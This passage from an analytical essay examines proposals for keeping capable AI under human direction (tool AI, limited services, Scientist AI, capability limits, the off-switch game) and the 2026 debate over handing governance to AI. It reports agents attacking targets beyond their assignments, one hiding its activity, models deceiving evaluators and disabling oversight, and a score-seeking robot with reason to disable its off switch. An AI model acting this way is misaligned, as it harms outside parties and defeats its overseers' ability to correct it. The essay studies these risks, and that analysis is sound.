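But a developer can avoid this problem without treating the model as a creature. It can train the model to describe its choices accurately and to say that nobody knows whether any experience accompanies them. People could still own the model, set its goals and switch it off. Training a model to talk about its own wellbeing has the opposite risk, since it may learn to report feelings it does not have. Researchers can test a model's statements about its preferences by giving it real choices, but they have no comparable test for its statements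 about its feelings.

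## Can a more capable machine be kept under human direction?

In Salib and Goldstein's model, conflict starts with an AI that has its own goals and a reason to resist deletion. Other researchers want to build capable machines that don't meet those conditions, by leaving out the power to act, lasting goals, or some combination of abilities. Each omission makes the machine less useful, and the designers disagree about how much.

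### An AI that only recommends

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, ask for another route or ignore the advice. The program isn't trying to get her to go anywhere, so it has no reason to trick her.

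Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. In the first, both work out which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. They differ only in the second step. An agent carries out the action, while a tool has no instruction to execute it and instead reports it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky distinguished this tool from the "oracle" in the writing he was criticising, an AI with its own goals that people had locked in a box and made to answer questions.

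He also answered several objections. If a tool needs more data, it can explain what it would collect and why, and once people have seen that this works, they can stop reviewing such requests one area at a time. A tool could help improve its own design in a process that ends after a set number of rounds. If people built agents anyway to gain power over their rivals, he thought the remedy was security against reckless programmers, who would probably also ignore any theory of safe AI.

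The user of a tool gives up speed and has to carry out its advice herself. This burden is small when the advice is a route through town. It is larger when the plan has thousands of steps, and her judgement then also protects her less. A commenter on the reposted objection imagines a program asked for peace on earth. It reports its leading action and invites the user to press Enter, and two years later only crickets are left. The program has no goals and has deceived nobody, but it has given its user a summary of a plan that she could not have devised and cannot check.

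### Many services with limited tasks

Preventing AI from carrying out actions would also rule out self-driving cars. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, would let machines act as separate services with limited tasks, without building a single general agent that rewrites itself and pursues open-ended goals.

His example is translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, and a machine could have far more than any person. But its task ends with the translated text. It has no plans for the future of the world, so it gains nothing by surviving or acquiring resources.

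Drexler thinks AI could still speed up AI research in this arrangement, because designing new services would itself be a service. A separate system would develop the translator, which would not do any development itself. Engineers could test a stable product before releasing it and use independently built systems to look for its faults.

Drexler believes that people would lose almost nothing by using a collection of AI services instead of a general agent, because they want particular tasks done, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single task needs every ability. A large enough collection could do whatever a general agent could. He expects competition in markets and on battlefields to push people to leave fast tactical decisions to machines. He sees much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, where speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice they get.

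Drexler's argument is less convincing for work that nobody can divide up in advance. Running a business for a year, for example, requires noticing when the plan has failed and choosing another. A service that did this by coordinating other services for profit would be close to the agent that Drexler wants to avoid. He concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that linked services might start to behave like an agent, and that systems built to maximise money are an especially difficult case. He also expects somebody to build general agents unless others actively prevent it.

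### Prediction without a stake in the result

Karnofsky's comparison with Google Maps is weaker for AI that learns from human writing. A language model may pick up human drives from its training text, and developers then reward it for answers that people like. Such a model could have a reason to mislead its user even if it could only talk.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to change how the machine learns, as well as what it can do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals, meaning a preference for some outcomes over others. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but cannot act. The proposed "Scientist AI" would be intelligent but have no goals and very little ability to act. One part would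 generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Removing the goals should be enough in principle, but the researchers would also restrict the system's actions because agency comes in degrees.

LawZero, a non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, published a formal argument for the design in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training data that separates claims from facts. If a company claimed on its website that a drug was safe, the system would learn that the company had made the claim, and would estimate separately whether it was true. Training would reward the system for explaining a fixed set of records and never for a prediction's effects on the world, so the system could not earn more reward by making a prediction come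 true.

The proof concerns predictors that would cause serious harm even with a safety check in place. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that these predictors are extremely rare among those that training might produce, and that nothing in the training favours them. If both assumptions hold, training is unlikely to produce one.

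The proof covers hidden goals that arise inside the predictor, but not ordinary mistakes or deliberate misuse. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also excludes the safety of more capable agents built on top of the predictor. The paper lists requirements for turning ordinary text into labelled claims but gives no finished method. LawZero proposed experiments to test the assumptions, and announced later in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the core components at scale. The case for Scientist AI therefore still rests mainly on theory.

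A predictor cannot book a flight or repair a program, so the 2026 design gives such jobs to a scaffold, separate code that people can inspect. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which the scaffold proposes installing a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences. If the predicted harm is too high, the system does not take the action. The scaffold restores much of the lost usefulness, but also agency. Bengio and colleagues had already warned that a user could make an agent by repeatedly asking a Scientist AI what to do next and feeding back the results. They propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to block dangerous requests, and say that this guard must be at least as capable as the system it guards.

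*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls Scientist AI an architectural bet and notes that most attempts at safety by design depart from the standard way of training leading models. A company would have to give up methods that already produce marketable products for a design that might be safer but has not yet proved competitive.

### Three abilities kept apart

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes restricting AI according to what a whole system can do. He would forbid machines that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. He would allow systems with any one of these abilities, or with two if their makers took great care. For example, the Go program AlphaGo is highly intelligent but narrow, a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but not very capable, and a small language model is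 general but neither autonomous nor highly intelligent.

Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer without the most powerful systems, and calls this "a real cost". He argues that biologists and doctors could still achieve a great deal with better tools, and that humanity can wait until more powerful machines are safe and still get nearly all the benefits. That is true of humanity, but not of a patient who will die before the cure arrives. His better argument is that building those machines before they are safe would expose the same patient to the risk of a catastrophe.

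The line would be hard to maintain because, Aguirre says, improving one of the three abilities tends to improve the others, and a very general and intelligent system may be easy to make autonomous. He therefore also wants legal limits on computing power, starting at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total for a model and 10²⁰ per second when it runs. He expects these limits to become harder to enforce as chips get cheaper, and less useful as better methods get more out of each operation.

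Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits what a system with some autonomy can do. By this he means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, ideally a mathematical proof. For example, engineers might prove that a person can always shut a program down. He says such proofs are possible now for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes AI will help extend them to much larger programs.

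*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no general test can correctly classify every agent as safe or unsafe. Suppose a checker can examine any agent and always declares it one or the other. Somebody could then write an agent that runs the checker on itself. This agent makes a dangerous request if the checker declares it safe and only harmless requests if the checker declares it unsafe, so the checker is wrong either way.

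That result is less damaging to Aguirre's proposal than it sounds, because a regulator doesn't need to be right about every agent. It could refuse a licence to any system that lacks a proof of safety. Its mistakes would then be refusals of safe systems. The public would lose some useful products, perhaps including most of today's leading models, which are nothing like short programs.

### Would agents win anyway?

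Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents both in the market and in learning. He says people want to be at their destination, rather than just have good directions to it. A person who has to approve each step also slows down the whole process. If her checks take half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. The faster the machine gets, the more a company gains by removing her.

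A person directing a more capable machine may eventually add only errors. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the computer but still contributed a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. Gwern writes that from about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern in tasks where AI was better than people.

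Gwern argues that a system learns faster if it can choose what to study and try things out. AlphaGo first reached the level of a professional by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that had not appeared in human games. A system that learns only from human records may also fail badly outside routine situations, because the records leave out the disasters that sensible people avoid. Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

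AI products have mostly moved from tools toward agents, as Gwern predicted. Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, a claim that a later forum post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, singles out as concrete enough to check. Early chatbots looked like his tools, since they gave answers and left people to act on them. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that AI still lagged in autonomy, though companies were already calling 2025 the "year of the agent". By August 2026, according to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier.

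The commercial advantage is less clear than the trend. In the same McKinsey report, the share of companies that saw any effect on their earnings stayed at 37 percent. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed a person to intervene. Removing that person speeds up the work only if the machine can do their part, and on most of those tasks it apparently couldn't. The figures give more support to Gwern's claim that companies want agents than to his claim that companies can do without the people who supervise them.

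In his argument about learning, Gwern uses "action" to mean both a choice made while learning and an act that affects the world. AlphaGo tried its moves on a simulated board, where the worst result was a lost game, and a model that chooses which pictures to study gains no power over the world. Drexler could accept that exploration produces better systems and still favor releasing only products with limited tasks. Gwern's argument is more damaging to Scientist AI, whose designers reject training by reward. Testing his argument would require training a Scientist AI with resources similar to those behind a leading agent and comparing the two.

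### When would a machine accept being switched off?

If companies keep building agents, it matters whether an agent could have its own reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines this through a robot that is considering an action but does not know whether it would be good for the person it serves. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer to her and let her either allow the action or switch the robot off.

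Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to its user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to the user and she always judges correctly, she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does better by deferring because she knows whether the action is good and it doesn't.

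Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e*, which simplifies to 6 − 10*e*. This is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. A more confident robot should likewise defer only to someone who makes mistakes less often than it would.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Deferring is better if her error rate is below |
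|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Never better |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by deferring to a person, even one who never errs, and loses if she might make a mistake. So as machines become better informed, they have less reason to accept correction unless their supervisors also improve. In the model, the person loses nothing by this when the robot's confidence is justified, though whether she should still have the final say is a separate question. But a robot that is wrongly confident will ignore her when it most needs correcting.

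The game assumes that the robot's only goal is to do what is good for the person. If its goal were instead a high test score, and it got 10 whenever it acted, whatever the effect on her, it would have a reason to disable the switch. Even a faultless person would stop it 40 percent of the time, so it would score 6 on average by deferring and 10 by acting without deferring. Making it less sure of what she wants would not help, because its goal would not depend on what she wants. The game therefore describes a goal that would make a machine accept correction, but does not show how to train a machine to have it.

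It also assumes that the person judges the action. If she approves everything, deferring is worth 2, the same as letting the robot act. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, asks when a manager with a fast and usually correct AI adviser will do no more than click "yes, go ahead".

### The failures and pauses of 2026

In 2026 the companies that build the most capable agents reported that some of them had acted outside their assigned tasks. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, METR investigated about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. It reported in August that about 700 had joined the attack and seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according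 to Anadolu Agency.

The British AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in a simulation, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the cyber-security filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

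OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic wrote that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with outside tools. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had broken its restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

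### Bad engineering or early loss of control?

People who see AI as a tool can explain all this as bad engineering and bad management. Anthropic configured its tests wrongly. OpenAI gave many agents a security test and a score to pursue, without making sure that they could reach only the intended targets. If a company let a powerful machine damage a neighbour's property, people would blame the company for failing to fence it in, and nobody would say that the machine had escaped human control. The companies also stopped their training and withheld a product, and the agents did not prevent them.

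People who fear succession see the same events as an early loss of control, and Christiano compares the July attack to how a takeover attempt would unfold. Their case is strongest on timing. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could have stopped them but did not know in time that it needed to, the weakness Wiener described in 1960.

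Some of the other evidence for this view is weaker. Keep the Future Human counts ChatGPT's refusal to help mix a poison, even for an OpenAI employee, as an early form of lost control. But OpenAI chose to train the model to refuse and could train it differently. The chapter also cites tests where models deceived their evaluators or tried to disable oversight. These are better evidence because nobody wanted the models to do that.

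The pauses and the shelved release fit either explanation. They show that OpenAI could still decide whether to train or sell a model. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it could not rely on the model to stay within limits, so it had less control over the model's behavior than over its release. Pausing work inside one company is also much easier than withdrawing a system that millions of customers already use.

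The two explanations imply different results after developers repair the faults. If the cause is bad engineering, agents should break their limits less often once they have less access and better-designed scores, and so should the next, more capable model. If capable agents find new ways to pursue a score, each repair should work for a while and then fail as models improve. The British comparison seems to favour the second explanation, since the rate for Astra was more than four times as high. But the institute counted completed attacks, and Astra may have succeeded more often at attacks that both models attempted. A better test would also count attempts and keep the companies' normal safeguards switched on.

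It would also help to know how agents behave when interrupted. An agent that stops when told to and accurately reports what it did is still under control in an important sense, even if it has gone somewhere it shouldn't. It is much harder to describe an agent as just a poorly restricted tool if it carries on or hides its activity, as Mythos 5 did. To show how common such behaviour is, companies would have to publish how many runs went as intended, how many did not, and whether their own staff or an outsider noticed the problems first.

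Evidence that bad engineering caused the failures would be only partly reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI both employ AI safety specialists, and both made serious mistakes in the same summer while competing to release better models. If competition keeps producing such mistakes, people could lose control even of agents that have no lasting goals of their own. The remedy would then include outside inspection and rules for every company, because better training methods would not stop a company from running a badly designed test.

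## Should people hand decisions to machines that decide better?

Even if people can control a capable machine, they may wonder whether to let it decide. If it decides better than they do, overruling it can make the outcome worse. In autumn 2026 this question grew into a public dispute about "handover", a deliberate and lasting transfer of decisions about society's direction from people to AI. Unlike Sutton and Faggella, supporters of handover mostly argue from human interests. They want people to survive and live well, and think AI might look after them better than human leaders do.

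### From driving to governing

The simplest case for handover is an argument from competence:

1. In some domain, AI makes better decisions than people.
2. Lives depend on those decisions.
3. If people keep making them, some people will die who could have lived.
4. It is wrong to let people die for the sake of keeping control.
5. People should therefore hand those decisions to AI.

Proponents base their argument on self-driving cars, Mills (2026) writes in *Scoop*, a story for the news site Axios. They say that once statistics show automated cars are safer than human drivers, people should logically drive far less, if at all.

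Driving suits the argument unusually well. Almost everyone agrees that a crash is a bad result, and cars make so many journeys that researchers can tell from crash statistics whether people or machines drive more safely. The passenger still chooses the destination, and a regulator can take self-driving cars off the road if they turn out to be dangerous.

Governing has none of these advantages. A lower speed limit saves lives but makes every journey longer, and people cannot work out from crash statistics how much delay a life is worth. So they may disagree about whether an AI government decides better even when they agree on all the facts. The argument also depends on the premise that governing themselves has no value to people apart from its results, or too little to outweigh the gains. Many people reject the equivalent premise in private life. A woman may be right to resent her parents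 choosing her career, even if they would choose a better one than she would.

### Alexander's versions of handover

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Against Against Handover* defends something close to that premise. It contrasts "true successionism", in which AIs kill people or override their interests, with "handoverism", in which people put their own interests first and conclude that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve them well. Alexander thinks the first is very bad and the second plausible. He sees the state as a service provider that helps individuals reach their goals. If robots can collect rubbish more safely and cleanly than people, he expects people to automate rubbish collection, and he sees no reason to treat legislators' work differently.

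Alexander discusses five versions of handing decisions to AI, from weakest to strongest. The weakest, "Kemalist AI", is meant to prevent a human dictatorship. A would-be tyrant today needs workers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced both, a president who commanded an AI army could stage a coup at any time. Requiring several officials to approve the army's orders would fail if they conspired. Alexander would therefore align the AI soldiers with democracy rather than with any person or group. He accepts that this is already a form of handover, because democracy's last safeguard would be the machines' values.

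In the second version, "President Claude", a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president. Alexander imagines a voter choosing between four human politicians and a perfectly aligned Claude 10. Claude cannot lie, wants only to serve, and has opinions closer to the voter's than any other candidate's are. He asks what reason the voter would have to reject it. In the third version, "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains an AI on their political views. The AI then votes as the citizen would if they were better informed and could spend thousands of hours negotiating. Citizens can overrule their AIs and vote directly.

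The fifth version is called "God". Teslo thinks he favours this one, and quotes him as saying that he would rather let a godlike AI "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", provided people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

An argument for one version may not support the next. The AI soldiers only have to refuse to help with a coup, so they don't need to decide better than people about taxes or schools. The case for them is strong if human soldiers are going to disappear anyway, but it does not show that machines should make laws. The comparison with rubbish collection does not support the strongest version either. A town that hires a contractor can still decide what it wants done and whether to renew the contract, whereas in the strongest version the contractor would make those decisions too and so would rule the town.

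### A plan to wait until 2040

Teslo says that the most concrete account of handover is *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that published the forecast *AI 2027* a year earlier. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down so that the world is ready.

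*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains why the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China. In its scenario, the American government realises it cannot control events while the AI race continues, but its analysts warn that China would carry on if America slowed down alone. The scenario assumes that America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would and sometimes try to thwart it. Alexander calls the plan a floor, meaning that politicians who reject it should offer a vision at least as good. He wrote some of the plan's text, so his praise is not independent.

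Ten more years would give researchers time to learn whether they could trust a superintelligence. But even if one passed every test, whether people should hand over control to it would also depend on how much they value governing themselves.

### Ball's defence of human primacy

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks that many people in the industry have accepted the end of human primacy without saying so openly. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only his own views, he imagines a company that can do almost everything without human labour. Its AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than human competitors who use AI. If human involvement only slows the company down, its managers and owners have a powerful incentive to stop steering it. If this happens throughout the economy, markets may come to serve machines'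 demands as much as people's, or more.

Ball allows that people might benefit tremendously if the machines valued them for their own sake. People might also become irrelevant, or a few might hold extraordinary power over everyone else. His example shows how handover could happen without anyone accepting the argument from competence, because owners need only fear a competitor that has already removed its human managers.

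The essay is based on a lecture Ball gave at Harvard on 22 October 2026. According to a hostile report in The Harvard Salient, he argued that people built civilisation and that this justifies their continued control of it. AI systems may "join that conversation", but it must remain a "human conversation", an attitude he calls "human chauvinism". The Salient objects that he values human activity merely because it is human, without explaining what is good about it.

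Ball could make a stronger case than the one from history by arguing that people do not usually have to earn the right to run their own affairs. The citizens of a badly governed country may govern themselves even if a wiser neighbour offers to do it for them, and even if their ancestors built nothing. This argument supports human control over human affairs, but it does not show that people may ignore the interests of machines, if machines have any.

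### What the company leaders say

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also quoted an old Anthropic slide, disclosed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

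Some of Mills's evidence comes from Amodei's public statements. In February Amodei told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But Mills also quotes him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

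Amodei denied the same day that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI. In his post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces, he calls turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" and distinguishes it from letting AI do specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thinks automation will save many lives, but he might limit it where AI builds its own successors too autonomously or where people need time to adapt to losing their jobs. He also urges caution when AI does alignment research, because people may be unable to trust the results. He thinks people will sometimes prefer to do things themselves.

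Amodei's distinction is clear for a car and for a president, but less clear for much of what governments do. Suppose an AI allocates donated kidneys. Predicting how long each patient would live with a new kidney is a task, but deciding whether a young patient should go ahead of someone who has waited longer is a small act of government. People could preserve the distinction by choosing the rule and letting the AI apply it. This would be harder if the rule became so complicated that only the AI could work out what it implied. The economy in Amodei's 2024 essay raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, although he wrote that the AI's judgements could derive from human values.

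Leaders at other companies have also opposed handover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in early November that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He also opposed a future in which people do whatever tasks AI systems consider worthy of reward, which sounds like a reference to Amodei's essay. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He added that a future with more human agency probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

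According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the alignment researcher Jan Leike disavows what Ball calls the silent consensus, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak also wants people to keep control. Barak proposes using AI to monitor other AI. Aligned systems would have to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the current path.

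The companies' claims about one another deserve the same caution. Mowshowitz says that the phrase "top AI executives" in the Axios story is largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI. He also finds Amodei's denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. Amodei accuses some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, which serves Anthropic's interests just as the original story serves its competitors'. All these companies sell increasingly autonomous AI. The Tribune cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after their leaders called for a slowdown.

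Mills's sources and Amodei could both be telling the truth, because employees may hold views that their chief executive rejects. Some employees may also expect a handover without wanting one. A man who builds AI at a large laboratory told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Ball, who criticises this view, likewise told Mills that people who hold it "don't always think it's good".

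### Is rule by AI a form of autocracy?

Amodei objects to governance by AI mainly on grounds of legitimacy. Advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it decides faster or better than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Evidence that AI governs well would not refute it, because he rejects the premise that only results matter.

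Alexander's best reply is that his AI president would win an election. Citizens are allowed to elect a fool, so it seems odd to forbid them to elect a wise machine. A parliament of personal AIs might represent people more faithfully than today's parliaments do. A nurse with no time to read a long bill would have a representative that had read all of it and shared her politics.

This is a good reply as long as voters can remove or overrule the machine. It fails for the "God" version, because people who vote to give up control permanently would still be ruled by an autocrat, even though they elected it. Elections would also give less assurance than they do now. Alexander fears that politicians will use AI propaganda to scare voters into supporting them, and the same propaganda could persuade voters to elect a bad machine.

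Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* applies the legitimacy objection to Amodei himself. It argues that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such powerful AI at all, and that nobody voted for what his company is doing. Amodei told CBS in September that he could imagine elected governments having some kind of joint governance or oversight, though this would take years. If Obsolete is right, Amodei has applied his principle too narrowly, but the principle still counts against rule by AI.

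### How would anyone know that the machine meant well?

Alexander supposes that Claude 10 is honest and has no desires of its own, but Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI is benevolent. The comparison with cars helps little here, because road statistics come from millions of journeys in which most failures are small, and nobody can hand over the world a thousand times and count how often it goes badly. A machine might also have built its good record while people could still replace it, which gave it a reason to behave well.

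In September Ball wrote that human experts could not, or soon would not be able to, give robust guarantees against dangerous behaviour by leading systems, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026). Researchers now check models partly by studying their written reasoning. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said this may work less well as models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

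Supporters of handing over decisions can answer that nobody can verify a politician's intentions either, and that voters always choose among imperfect candidates. Researchers can test a model on thousands of invented crises before giving it authority, which they cannot do with a politician. They could also start it on small decisions, such as a town's bus timetable, and give it larger ones as its record grew.

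Despite these advantages, an AI's power might lack the limits that a human leader's has. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Ball argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers who were willing to cooperate. Alexander's case for AI soldiers starts from the same point. But human soldiers differ, and some may refuse an order that others would obey. If every AI soldier were a copy of one model, a mistake about what democracy requires would affect the whole army at once. Several independently built models would reduce that risk, unless their makers had all used similar data and made the same mistake.

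### A decision that people could not take back

The columnist Ezra Klein raises the problem of irreversibility with a thought experiment. In a *New York Times* column, translated into Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, he offers Americans a red button that would make China the world's leading power. China would move so far ahead that Americans could barely understand the frontiers of science and the economy. In return, Americans would become richer than ever, with new medicines and cheap energy, and might no longer need to work, but they could never regain control. Klein thinks technological visionaries are offering a more extreme version of this deal, with AI in China's place.

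The example is useful because the deal goes well by every material measure, so anyone who refuses must care about something else. That may be control for its own sake, but an American might also refuse because she doubts that the Chinese government would keep its side of the bargain, or because she dislikes losing to a rival. To separate these motives, Klein would have to change the example so that the wealth was guaranteed to last and the offer came from a power that Americans did not resent.

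Even if an AI governs better, people need not hand it power permanently. They can decide every few years whether to renew its mandate, and so get the benefits while keeping the chance to correct a mistake. This would work only if enough people still knew how to govern without the AI, and if the AI would give up power when its term ended.

Alexander gives a reason to want something more permanent than a renewable mandate for the AI. Leaving people in charge could also be irreversible, because a dictator with an AI army might never fall. Defenders of freedom would therefore have to stop every attempt at tyranny, and each renewal of the mandate might give a would-be dictator another chance. This is a serious argument for a lasting ban on private or presidential control of AI armies. It does not justify making every other decision permanent, because a mistake in tax law, for example, would not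 put a dictator in power.

### Does competition leave people a choice?

Competition may push people to hand over decisions before anyone has settled these objections. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, says that handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that betting on the future of machines has predicted success better than anything else in recent decades, so organisations with all sorts of goals commit more of themselves to machines. A company or country that kept people in charge would then lose to one that did not.

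If this is correct, it explains why handover might happen but does not show that it would be good. It also weakens the argument from competence. In Ball's example, the owners step aside because the machines win in the market, but a company can win in the market without making better decisions for the public. For example, a lender that dropped human review might approve loans faster than its rivals but ruin more of its borrowers.

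The best reply is that governments and companies can change the terms of the competition. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which America and China do this through a hypothetical agreement. Ball wrote in September that the era of racing should end, and that he saw no reason to envy a country for being faster to build machines that it, too, could not control. Altman has said that companies would have to guard against both accidental and intentional transfers of control, according to Business Today. Accidental transfers are hard to notice, so Apollo Research wants companies to report to the government how much of their AI development they have automated. None of these proposals yet shows how to hold a rival to its promises.

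Mowshowitz opposes handover, but he writes that "The Plan is No Plan", meaning that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is unwanted and have nothing better to offer. The only alternative he knows of that is less doomed than handover is not to build superintelligent AI. He argues that every other suggestion he has seen either involves something worse or would soon fail. In *AI #197*, he adds that even people who aligned a superintelligence would face strong pressure to let it take over.

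Barak's proposal challenges this most directly, since people would keep control with the help of very capable AI monitors. Mowshowitz replies that it would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Altman and Brockman may have moved towards a different kind of cap. *We Did Warn You* (therandomarchivist, 2026), a satirical blog post, describes them publishing an article on 30 November that proposes that developers agree to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people.

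A strict enough limit would come close to Mowshowitz's own plan, because nobody would build a machine far more intelligent than its supervisors. His claim is then partly a matter of definition, since he can count any limit that works as a decision not to build superintelligence. The narrow systems that Suleyman proposes would be a better test of the claim. If a machine could far surpass doctors at diagnosis but lacked the breadth to run a hospital, people could have some of the benefits of superintelligence without handing over control. Mowshowitz would have to show that companies could not keep such machines narrow for long, and their rush to build general agents gives him some reason to think they couldn't.

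## How reliance on machines becomes dependence

People can come to depend on a machine without deciding to hand anything over, even if it does exactly what they ask. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh explains how in *The tragedy of the master* (2015). He argues that people remaining the masters of robots is a greater problem than the enslavement by robots that others had warned about.

Coeckelbergh's argument starts from Hegel's account of a master and a slave. The master gives the orders, but the slave works on the world and so learns how it behaves. Coeckelbergh puts machines in the slave's place and argues that automation threatens to make people "vulnerable, alienated, and automated masters". They are vulnerable because they need the machine, and alienated because they no longer deal with the world directly. In his view, supervising the machine does not solve this, because only direct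 labour on nature counts as work. A farmer who watches a robot harvester on a screen is not working in this sense, but she is when she repairs it, because repair takes know-how.

*What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025) objects that the master depends on the slave only in a weak sense, and that his position defeats itself only if he wants certain things, such as recognition from an equal. People do not seek recognition from machines such as dishwashers, so that part of Hegel's argument matters little for machines. Coeckelbergh himself questions whether the language of master and slave suits technology. However, the claim about lost skill does not depend on Hegel, and researchers can test it.

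### Experts who go back to working without AI

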